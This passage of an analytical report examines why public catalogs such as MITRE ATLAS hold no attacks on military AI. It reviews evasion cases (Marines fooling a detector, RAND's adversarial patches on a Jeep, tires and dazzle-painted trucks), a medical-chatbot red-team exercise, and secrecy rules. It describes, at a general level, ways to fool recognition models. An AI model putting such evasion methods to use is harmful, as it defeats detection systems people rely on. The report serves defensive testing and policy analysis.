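| ‖x + δ − t‖ − ‖x − t‖ | ≤ ‖δ‖

The distance to a template can't change by more than the size of the change to the image. A small alteration can therefore change the result only if two templates already fit almost equally well, or if the match is already close to the limit for "unknown". A neural network has no such built-in guarantee and can amplify a tiny change from layer to layer, which is how Szegedy and colleagues changed a network's answers with alterations that people could hardly see.

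The old results could therefore lead a red team to underestimate or overestimate how easily a neural network can be fooled. They provide almost no evidence about small, carefully calculated changes, which may be much more dangerous to a neural network. But a network trained on many different T-72s might learn to ignore fuel drums. Kosovo is an even poorer guide to success rates, because a dummy that fooled a pilot at 15,000 feet might look nothing like a tank in a drone's infrared image.

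The record is good evidence that a capable enemy will try these methods, but poor evidence of how often they would work today. A defense team could use it to choose tests, then measure the results on its own sensor and model. The tests should include bare vehicles that the model has never seen, which the Lincoln test lacked. The team should also note the step at which each target is lost, because retraining the part of the software that tells tanks from trucks won't help if a net keeps a tank from being detected.

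## Published military tests and open reports from recent wars

Some recent military evidence about fooling recognition software is public, including several American tests and photographs of Russian trucks and bombers that someone seems to have disguised to fool such software. Yet ATLAS has no case study of an attack on a military AI system. Some of the public material describes no attack, and much of the rest lacks the details a case study needs.

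### Deliberate deception and ordinary failure

One test comes from Squad X, a DARPA program to help infantry squads sense people approaching them. Phil Root, deputy director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, described it to the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who retold it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

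The model detected none of the eight Marines, who avoided looking like the walking people it had learned to recognize. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The Marines' tricks were evasion attacks, even though the Marines calculated nothing. Some of them moved in pairs, so their eight attempts weren't fully independent. If they had been, the result would put the detection rate for such tricks below about 31%, with 95% confidence.

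A bigger problem is that Root's published account doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day. If it missed most of them too, the cardboard box made little difference. The account also gives no date or model name, and Root seems to be the only source. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a review of the book, repeats the story with yards instead of meters. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

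An Air Force test had a similarly bad result without any deception. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, its accuracy was about 25%.

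The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence, not its operators' estimate. Simpson blamed the training data. Military Times dates the test to 2021 and writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes only a test. Neither article gives the number of images.

Nobody attacked the program, so MITRE would be right to leave this test out of ATLAS. The test still matters to a red team, because an enemy who guesses which views are missing from the training data could cause the same failure on purpose. The program's false confidence makes this worse, because operators who double-checked only its doubtful answers would have missed most of its mistakes.

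### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that often works for the Pentagon, has published the most detailed argument that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) considered a scenario in which American forces search for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted speech.

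The researchers used stand-in models and public data, not military systems. In their most realistic experiment, they drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the Jeep, placed others on the ground along its route, and ran three vehicle detectors on the video. To give the attack its best chance, they designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors.

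When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero, but printed patches reduced it much less. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared. Even at 100 feet, the published examples show the software still detecting the Jeep, but as two objects instead of one. The researchers estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from realistic distances.

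They also argue that a moving vehicle would soon give itself away. Suppose a patch fools the software in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the software would still identify the vehicle once every

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. But neighboring frames are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The correct identifications would then come in clusters, with much longer gaps between them.

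The other experiments were digital:

| Model and attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier; attacker knows everything about it | 73% | 8% |
| Image classifier; attacker knows neither its design nor its training data | 73% | 18% |
| Radar detector; simulated corner reflector at the center of each vehicle | 57 | 32 |
| Speaker identification; calculated noise | 82% | 70% |
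| Speaker identification; added static | 82% | 56% |
| Speaker identification; lower sampling rate | 82% | 32% |

The radar score runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. The other scores are plain accuracy.

These results support the researchers' conclusion less well than the Jeep does. The researchers say a main obstacle for attackers is how much they need to know, but an attacker who knew almost nothing about the image classifier cut its accuracy to 18%. When the researchers heavily blurred the attacker's training images to simulate an enemy with different data, accuracy still fell to 20%. They suggest that their images were so uniform that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target. An enemy whose images differed in more than sharpness might reduce accuracy less.

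The speech comparison is unfair to the sophisticated attack because the researchers used noise designed to fool transcription software against software that identifies speakers. It's not surprising that cruder tricks did better. The noise also stopped working when they transmitted it by radio, which is a much stronger reason to doubt its military value.

The researchers retrained the radar detector on vehicles with reflectors, and its score recovered to 56. But the reflector was always at the center of the vehicle, and a crew could put it elsewhere. In the later study by Lemeire and colleagues, the positions and angles of the reflectors made a very large difference.

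RAND's study also covers only hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. A defense team therefore can't use the study as a reason to skip decoys, which the Yugoslavs used on a large scale in Kosovo. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study for the broader claim that academic attacks may fail in the real world. That fairly summarizes the Jeep trial, but RAND tested only a few of the attacks in the literature.

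*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns limited to a fixed palette, closer to current camouflage design, and offers them as a red-team tool for defense organizations. Tests on real military camouflage are harder to arrange because few public images exist. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), researchers collected photographs of 15 types of military vehicle but had camouflaged examples of only seven. The 303 camouflaged images were mostly close-ups from the ground, which are a poor substitute for images taken from a drone.

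### Eight hundred findings about medical chatbots

The Pentagon has also published results from a red-team exercise on language models. In the fall of 2024, its Chief Digital and AI Office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked clinicians and healthcare analysts to look for problems in three popular models. The participants had the models summarize clinical notes and act as a medical advice chatbot. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part and produced over 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities.

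That is about four findings per person, but the published accounts don't give the number of attempts, the severity of the problems or the number of duplicates. The Pentagon's one example, in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), was demographic bias. A chatbot can give worse advice to some groups of patients without anyone attacking it, so an unknown share of the 800 findings has nothing to do with adversarial machine learning.

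When DefenseScoop asked which models the participants had tested, a Pentagon spokesperson said the office had masked the names to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation. This is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it doesn't explain keeping them secret afterward. The participants used fictional patients, so medical privacy was probably not the main obstacle to publishing examples.

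MITRE would need to know the prompts and which model answered them to write a case study. Defense testers may learn more, since the Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets and write a playbook for similar exercises elsewhere in the department.

### Tires on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed tires on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Some observers thought the tires were for physical protection. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tires might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that compare their infrared view of a target with stored images. Ukraine had several missiles with infrared seekers, including Storm Shadow and, reportedly, a version of its own Neptune.

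In a public discussion in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tires Russia places on aircraft a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation by the US military. Moore was well placed to know, but in her quoted remarks she doesn't identify a weapon, model or test. She describes how tires affect software in general, which isn't evidence of what Russian commanders intended.

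Russia has not explained the tires, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. The Russian news site www1.ru presents their purpose as fact in *Why tires are placed on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers* (2025), but the official it cites is Moore. The American journalists, the American official and the Russian site are therefore not three independent sources.

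The explanation is still plausible, but if it is right, the tires may provide little evidence about neural networks. A missile that compares its view with stored images works much like the template systems of the 1990s, so the tires may confuse it in the same way that fuel drums confused one of those systems about a T-72.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from real aircraft. The War Zone doesn't report whether the silhouettes diverted any missiles. Other deceptions in this war clearly target people. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes dummy weapons that make attack drones look more dangerous, so that Ukrainian crews waste effort on them.

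### Striped trucks on Ukrainian roads

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian trucks painted in black-and-white patterns appeared on social media. Newdick, in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaflike shapes. At the time, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometers from the front with weapons that included the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs about $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator selects a target, which software may have flagged, and the drone flies into it.

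Several people have explained the paint, but none of them has published a measurement:

| Who | What they said | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian military bloggers | The paint is meant to confuse drones' guidance; one doubts it will work on modern software | Photographs, perhaps contacts in the army |
| Todd Humphreys, University of Texas at Austin | Striped trucks don't look like the images the software learned from | General knowledge of machine learning |
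| Branka Marijan, Project Ploughshares | The paint would offer very little protection against thermal cameras | Reports about the drones' sensors |
| Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology initiative | Russia keeps testing new camouflage, and Ukraine keeps adapting | Inside knowledge, but no details |

The bloggers' and Marijan's comments come from a France 24 article, which Modern Ghana republished as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The other two spoke to RFE/RL. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) gives the same purpose as the bloggers but cites only "available information". Both armies also have reasons to mislead. Russia may want its drivers to feel safer, and Ukraine would gain from hiding the camouflage's success if it works or letting Russia keep wasting paint on it if it doesn't.

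The paint could backfire. Humphreys notes that a person can easily see through the disguise, and Brave1 says a human authorizes every strike. The stripes would therefore help mainly if the software failed to point out the truck to a busy operator, or if the drone lost track of it during the final approach. A red team would have to test the two failures separately, because the system may use one model to find the truck and another to follow it.

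Ukraine could measure the first effect fairly easily by running its software on footage of striped and plain trucks filmed from the same height on the same road. If it has done this, it hasn't published the results.

Any benefit may not last long. Humphreys expects each pattern to have a "brief shelf life", though he thinks retraining would take thousands of images. Zhang and colleagues estimated that developing a response would take days to weeks and installing a software update would take hours. Moore worried about much slower updates. If an army needed six months to adapt to tires, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings. Marijan warns that software trained too aggressively on stripes might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo. This is a serious concern on roads that soldiers and civilians share.

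Some public evidence suggests the opposite. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, provided it constantly receives new battlefield data. Both claims could be true, since a green net and a zebra pattern exploit different weaknesses.

Reports may also be scarce because, until recently, there were few AI systems on the battlefield to attack. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russia and Ukraine both had trouble developing and using drones with machine learning. The first Russian Shahed drone with a camera and an AI module appeared in combat that same month, according to *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner.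 In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted another Russian drone model, which selects its own targets.

### The striped trucks as an ATLAS case study

The public reports on the trucks would fill in only part of an ATLAS record:

| Part of an ATLAS record | What is public about the trucks |
|---|---|
| Actor | Russian forces; unit unknown |
| Target | Probably recognition software on Ukrainian drones, perhaps the Hornet; model unknown |
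| Date | First photographs in late May 2026 |
| Steps | Someone painted the trucks; how they chose or tested the patterns is unknown |
| Effect on the model | Unknown |
| Reporter | Bloggers and journalists, not the operator of the drones |
| References | Several, mostly relying on the same few photographs |

ATLAS has accepted thin evidence before, such as the VirusTotal uploads and the hidden message in Check Point's malware prototype, but both records describe how real products or models responded. No one outside the two armies knows whether the trucks caused any model to make a mistake, so MITRE would have good reason to wait. The trucks also appeared only two months before the July 2026 data file, well within MITRE's usual delay.

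The DARPA trial is a better candidate. It has a known actor, an undisputed purpose, simple steps and a clear result, and it has been public since 2023. The target was a prototype, but MITRE has already accepted Zenity's attack on a customer service agent that Zenity built itself.

There is no public sign that anyone submitted the trial or that MITRE rejected it. Most likely, nobody wrote it up. Security companies submit cases partly for the publicity, whereas DARPA had little to gain from another account of a cardboard box defeating its robot's detection system. MITRE's staff could draft the record themselves and ask Root for the missing details, starting with how often the system detected a Marine who walked normally.

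## Secrecy rules and military incidents

Ukraine's forces may know whether the striped trucks fooled their drones, and Ukraine can decide what to publish. If an enemy hid a truck from an American drone, US officials could withhold information about the attack under several rules, any one of which could keep the case out of ATLAS.

### Grounds for keeping an attack secret

Most US secrecy rules come from a single presidential order, which appears on the National Archives' website as *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only under four conditions:

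- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories.
- The official can describe how disclosure could damage national security.

An attack on a military model would easily fit at least two of the categories of information that can be classified: "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. Skylight Cyber could publish its attack on Cylance partly because the government had no claim to the work.

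These conditions allow an official to classify an attack but don't require it. An official with significant doubt should leave the information unclassified, and nobody may classify it to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. That last rule is hard to enforce here because the same flaw can be both embarrassing and dangerous. If a drone can't recognize a truck under a checkered tarpaulin, for example, an official could honestly say that an enemy might exploit the flaw.

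Few people make this judgment from scratch. Agencies write classification guides, which list the facts that staff must protect and the level of secrecy for each. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify something and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone applied an earlier decision to a new document. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives these figures and warns that the agencies' data was poor. Even so, nearly all the decisions were clearly derivative. Someone writing a guide for a drone program may therefore have decided that a fooled drone is a secret years before the attack happened.

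Agencies can also keep unclassified information from the public. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that a law or policy requires them to protect even though it isn't classified. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon used this label in July 2026 to block a public report on the F-35 fighter.

The CUI label protects a record less than classification does when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. Classified records have their own exemption, which FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* connects to the order's eight categories. CUI has no general exemption, but the Pentagon asked Congress for one in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

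Defense contracts also commonly bar contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their work without the government's approval. A contractor who finds something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

### From the drone operator to the archive

Suppose that in March 2027 the software on an American drone misses a row of trucks under checkered tarpaulins. An analyst notices them the next day while reviewing the video. A public account of the attack could stop at any of these stages:

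| Stage | What happens | Ground for refusing release |
|---|---|---|
| Drone unit | The analyst reports the missed trucks | The program's guide makes flaws in its software secret |
| Contractor | Engineers reproduce the mistake | The contract forbids publication without approval |
| Program office | Officials write a full report and plan a fix | The report describes a weapon's vulnerability |
| Intelligence agency | Analysts add how the enemy learned of the flaw | The details could expose a source |
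| ATLAS | An engineer drafts a case study | The engineer can't get permission to submit it |
| Records request | A journalist asks for the report | The report is classified, or its existence is |
| Archive | The report turns 25 years old | The flaw still affects a weapon in use |

When a journalist requests records of an attack, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a report if the report's existence is classified. The journalist then can't tell whether the attack was kept secret or never happened.

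Several offices may have to agree before anything is released. If five offices each had an 80% chance of approving a release and decided independently, all five would approve it only about a third of the time.

Officials can keep the report secret for up to 25 years. If nobody objects, it will normally be declassified on December 31, 2052. An agency head can exempt information that would reveal current vulnerabilities or impair advanced technology in an American weapon, which could delay release until the end of 2077, or 2102 in extraordinary cases.

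These deadlines apply to records of permanent historical value. Agencies may destroy other records on a regular schedule, and a drone unit's log of missed trucks could easily be among them. If the report contains another agency's information, that agency normally gets to review it too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, such referrals can delay the release of historical records for decades.

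### Barriers inside the government

Keeping red team reports secret from the public would matter less to defense testing if the teams could read one another's. The best public evidence on whether they can is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, an October 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers hacking of weapons in general, not attacks on machine learning.

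GAO found no department-wide guidance on classifying such flaws. Air Force guidance and officials indicated that flaws in fielded weapons were typically at least Top Secret, and that details of threats were even more restricted. The interviews revealed several consequences:

- Officials running one heavily connected weapon had no information about flaws in the systems it connected to.
- After an attack on a weapon, intelligence agencies would not give the officials in charge of it specific details.
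- Pentagon staff who assessed flaws across many weapons could not tell other programs what they had learned about specific ones.
- Some operators and network defenders lacked the clearances to read about threats to their own systems.
- Some Navy ships had nowhere to receive or store highly classified information.

Experts also told GAO that designers could repeat a flaw in a new weapon because they didn't know it had caused trouble in an old one. Similarly, a team testing a drone's object detector might spend weeks on prompt injections from ATLAS without knowing that a neighboring program had a classified report of tarpaulins causing detection errors.

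The executive order treats the Defense Department as one agency for most sharing, so the Army can usually pass a secret report to the Navy without the consent of whoever wrote it. But each reader still needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the contents. A red team will have trouble proving that it needs to know about an attack it has never heard of. Officials can also restrict especially sensitive work to a small group by putting it in a special access program.

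Lawfare's *Reducing Cyber Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* suggested after the audit that the rules on sharing might have to change. The problem has not gone away. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated classification procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported the rollout of a system meant to help the department manage its growing volume of classified material.

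More consistent markings would help if staff often overclassify harmless reports. They would help much less with reports whose high classification is correct, because a red team would still need permission to read them.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and helps protect classified systems, could pass warnings between some of these programs. In 2023 its outgoing director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI security center within the office where NSA works with private companies and foreign partners (Insurance Journal, 2023). The center is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, according to its web page. Its work includes finding and countering weaknesses in AI that affect the United States and its allies.

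The center publishes general advice. In spring 2026, NSA (2026) joined Australia's cybersecurity center and others in releasing guidance on AI agents, then released its own guidance on a protocol that connects models to outside tools. Such advice can help a company or an army secure a new system, but it isn't a record of attacks. NSA's page on the center gives no figures on attacks against military models.

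In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the center another task: to help develop partnerships with willing AI companies within about four months. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises. President Trump also ordered defense and intelligence agencies to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks. This could let several programs test the same model, though sharing a model doesn't necessarily mean sharing reports of how an enemy fooled it.

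The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers adversarial attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The president also promised a classified annex, but outsiders can't tell whether it contains rules for reporting attacks.

### What the silence can show

The ATLAS incidents may include no military targets because such attacks are rare or because governments hide them well. A simple model helps distinguish between these explanations.

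Let L be the average number of attacks that armed forces would have discovered and recorded by now, and d the chance that any one of them becomes public. If attacks happen and become public independently, the number of public attacks follows a Poisson distribution with mean Ld. The chance of seeing none is

P(none public) = exp(−L × d)

With L = 10 and d = 0.02, this is exp(−0.2), or about 82%. The table gives other combinations:

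| Average number of recorded attacks | 2% chance each becomes public | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 14% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that there have been no attacks or an average of ten. If each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public, the absence of public reports should raise their confidence that there were none only from 50% to 55%. If the chance is 50%, their confidence should rise to over 99%.

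The lack of public cases is still evidence against very large numbers of attacks. If d is the chance that a recorded attack becomes public, an average of more than about 3/d recorded attacks would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing none. That limit is about 150 attacks if d is 0.02, and 6 if d is 0.5. So even someone who thinks governments are extremely secretive has some reason to doubt that they have recorded a thousand attacks.

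The assumption that attacks become public independently is probably wrong, because one classification guide may cover every attack on a program. In the extreme case, one decision reveals or hides all ten attacks. A 50% chance of release then means a 50% chance that none becomes public, instead of 0.7%. Shared rules therefore make the absence of public reports weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

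Nobody outside government knows d, and it must vary with the kind of attack. An attack that caused a drone to strike friendly troops would probably lead to an investigation and news reports, while one that let a truck pass undetected might lead to neither. The enemy could also reveal the attack, since it isn't bound by American rules, but that would help the Americans fix their software.

GAO's audit suggests that a catalog can miss most military flaws if it requires a named target and a published account. Testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017, but GAO's public examples don't name the weapons. However, these were test results, and a military may find it easier to hide its own test than an enemy's attack.

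L also excludes attacks that nobody noticed. In one of the tests, testers rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

If an attack on a military system is unlikely to be disclosed, the public record would look much the same after ten attacks as after none. The record therefore can't show whether armies are hiding many attacks or there have been none. Either claim needs other evidence, such as captured equipment or a soldier's testimony.

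### The case for secrecy

Publishing a weapon's flaw helps the enemy most before the flaw is fixed, and weapons take a long time to fix. Cylance had a patch three days after it learned of its flaw. By contrast, officials from one weapon program told GAO that they were expected to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that full testing could take months. Some deployed weapons get new software only when they return to particular locations. If the Pentagon published a flaw as soon as a fix existed, some crews could go into combat with a flaw that the enemy had read about.

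Secrecy may also reduce the pressure to make repairs. One test report showed that a program had corrected only 1 of 20 known flaws. The next group of testers used the same flaws to take control of the weapon. Program officials said they had a solution but had not implemented it, and blamed the contractor. It is hard to know whether publicity would have helped, but secrecy did little to protect the weapon from the testers.

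The argument for secrecy is strongest when a red team finds a flaw that the enemy doesn't know about. It is weaker after an enemy attack because the attacker already knows the method, though they may not know whether the method worked. If an American report confirmed that checkered tarpaulins hid trucks from a particular drone, the enemy would use more tarpaulins, and other countries might copy the tactic. Officials could often publish the general method and withhold the result.

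### Partial release and its precedents

A public summary of the tarpaulin case could be very short: an enemy covered vehicles with patterned material, an aerial image model missed them, and an analyst later found them on video. It would omit the drone, the place, the pattern and the number of trucks missed. ATLAS could probably include it, since it already lists exercises against unnamed services. A red team would learn that someone had used the method in war and how the operators found out, but not how often it works.

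US law already requires something similar for weapons testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sends Congress an annual report on how new weapons perform. The law, quoted in the Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026), requires the director to submit an unclassified version at the same time if the report is classified or controlled.

This precedent has recently weakened. On July 30, 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered public facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now officially need a military access card, but in mid-August the watchdog group POGO found many of the reports still available at their old addresses. POGO says the change appears to violate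 federal law.

The Pentagon's concern about combining facts is reasonable. The executive order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new and damaging. Ten vague summaries of attacks on image models might together show which American drone has the weakest software. But foreign intelligence services have had years to copy the old reports, so removing the links now mostly hinders other readers. The office also has fewer people to write careful public versions, having lost about 74% of its staff, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

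A classified supplement would help red teams more than a public summary. Officials could attach the pattern, the sensor and the success rate to the matching ATLAS technique number, so testers with clearances could find them under a familiar entry. The executive order encourages a similar practice of putting a small amount of secret material in an addendum and leaving the rest of a document unclassified. The supplement would have to be classified at the lowest workable level, because at Top Secret it could be unavailable to the ships and operators that GAO identified.

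Aviation offers a model for anonymous reports. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. This works well partly because many airlines fly the same aircraft, so a report about a confusing cockpit display could come from thousands of pilots. A military report would be harder to disguise, even in MITRE's incident-sharing scheme.

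Publishing only yearly totals would reveal less. If the Pentagon announced that it had recorded between one and ten attacks on image models in a year, outsiders would no longer have to guess L from the lack of published reports. But a country that had tried 50 attacks could infer that most of them had gone unnoticed, so the Pentagon might prefer to publish the figure a few years late.

Allies could also pool what they know. MITRE started a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI in March 2023, and Ukraine probably has more recent experience of camouflage against drones than any NATO member. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners who need it, but that an adversary might steal American secrets from a partner with weaker security.

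Sharing among allies may even make publication less likely. Under the executive order, officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of information from a foreign government would damage national security. A Ukrainian report on striped trucks could therefore lead an American red team to add them to its tests, but the report itself might never appear in ATLAS.

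## Whether defense test plans follow the catalogs

The catalogs can tilt defense testing toward civilian threats only if they lean civilian, test planners rely on them, and that reliance changes what the planners test. The catalogs do lean civilian, since ATLAS has no case study with a military AI target. But planners can also learn about threats elsewhere. For example, a red team that hears about striped trucks from an ally can test for them without opening ATLAS. The public evidence that planners rely on the catalogs is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence about the effect on tests.

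### Mandatory rules and advisory guidebooks

A mention of ATLAS in a binding rule would matter much more than one in a list of further reading. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what programs must do, while guidebooks add detail.

The most relevant rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI. Operational tests check whether a system works under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate models with science-based methods, and the manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs as one example of what to measure. Testers may also track how a model performs under attack. The sections on responsibilities and on testing across a system's life give planners a reason to test for attacks but don't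 mention ATLAS or the NIST catalog.

The manual also calls for an independent test dataset that the developers never see. It has to represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for misleading inputs. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defense planning. For a vehicle detector, this should lead planners to test under military conditions, regardless of what ATLAS contains.

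These procedures cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and exclude generative AI. Recent additions to ATLAS mostly concern language models or agents, so a planner who follows the manual would have little use for most of them. A planner testing a military chatbot gets no procedures from the manual and might depend on ATLAS more. But military chatbots resemble civilian systems far more than missile seekers do, so the planners most likely to rely on ATLAS may be the ones its civilian cases mislead least.

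The Department of Defense has separate guidance for tests during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, and its references include the paper in which Szegedy and colleagues showed this. Its list of websites omits ATLAS, and its references have no entry under MITRE, NIST or Vassilev. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods.

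Another guidebook covers cyber testing during development, and it may be where a catalog is most likely to shape military tests. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center for cybersecurity, it has appendices on assessing cyber threats and mapping the parts of a system that an attacker could reach. The Pentagon also planned an online appendix on AI-enabled systems for August 2025. Readers need a military access card to open the main guidebook, so outsiders can't easily check what guidance it contains on ATLAS.

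### The risk guide that relies on ATLAS

The best evidence that defense officials use a catalog is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which by its own description "heavily relies on ATLAS". The guide takes threats from ATLAS, matches them to security controls, and refers readers to the ATLAS website for fuller descriptions. It applies to any AI system the Pentagon operates, including those in weapons. Its references include NIST AI 100-1, a general framework for managing AI risks, but not the similarly named NIST AI 100-2.

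The guide recommends ATLAS but does not require it. Each organization decides which of the suggested controls suit its system, and the guide describes its tables as a reasonable starting point, not a complete analysis.

For systems in use, the guide lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction and denial of service. The list includes access to the physical environment but not decoys or disguises. The guide suggests the same general protections for all 23: configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These could help against model theft, but they would not stop a crew from placing a decoy, such as an inflatable truck, where a drone will see it.

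This looks like the suspected civilian skew, but there are two other explanations. The guide is about cybersecurity, so it would probably have focused on computers and networks even without ATLAS. It also seems to be based on an old edition of ATLAS. It refers to "ML Supply Chain Compromise", which MITRE now calls "AI Supply Chain Compromise", and MITRE added its entry on decoys and disguises only in March 2025, four months before the guide's date.

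The guide is also mainly a tool for choosing defenses. It suggests penetration testing of models, in which testers try to break in, and a tester could easily turn the 23 threats into a checklist. But the guide leaves specific test requirements to other documents and says that some threats need testing in a realistic, contested environment. It therefore shows that Pentagon officials rely on ATLAS when they choose protections, which is only indirect evidence about red team plans.

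MITRE has encouraged this use of its catalog. It published *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that combines ATLAS with NIST standards to select and assess security controls. *SAFE-AI* is therefore better evidence of what MITRE wants planners to do than of what planners actually do.

The NATO exploratory team that ATLAS staff started in 2023 is even weaker evidence that test plans follow the catalog. MITRE wrote that the team would address threats to AI-enabled systems and concerns about their assurance, but its announcement doesn't mention any NATO rule or recommendation to use ATLAS. The team may have introduced allied officials to the catalog, but that wouldn't show that they changed any test plans.

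### SABER

Military planners had few established procedures for attacking AI when DARPA invited proposals in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The agency wanted to build a red team that could attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones under realistic conditions.

The announcement does not name either catalog, nor do two other documents from that month, the program manager's slides (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*) and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). An earlier notice, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025), cites four academic papers and a contract notice.

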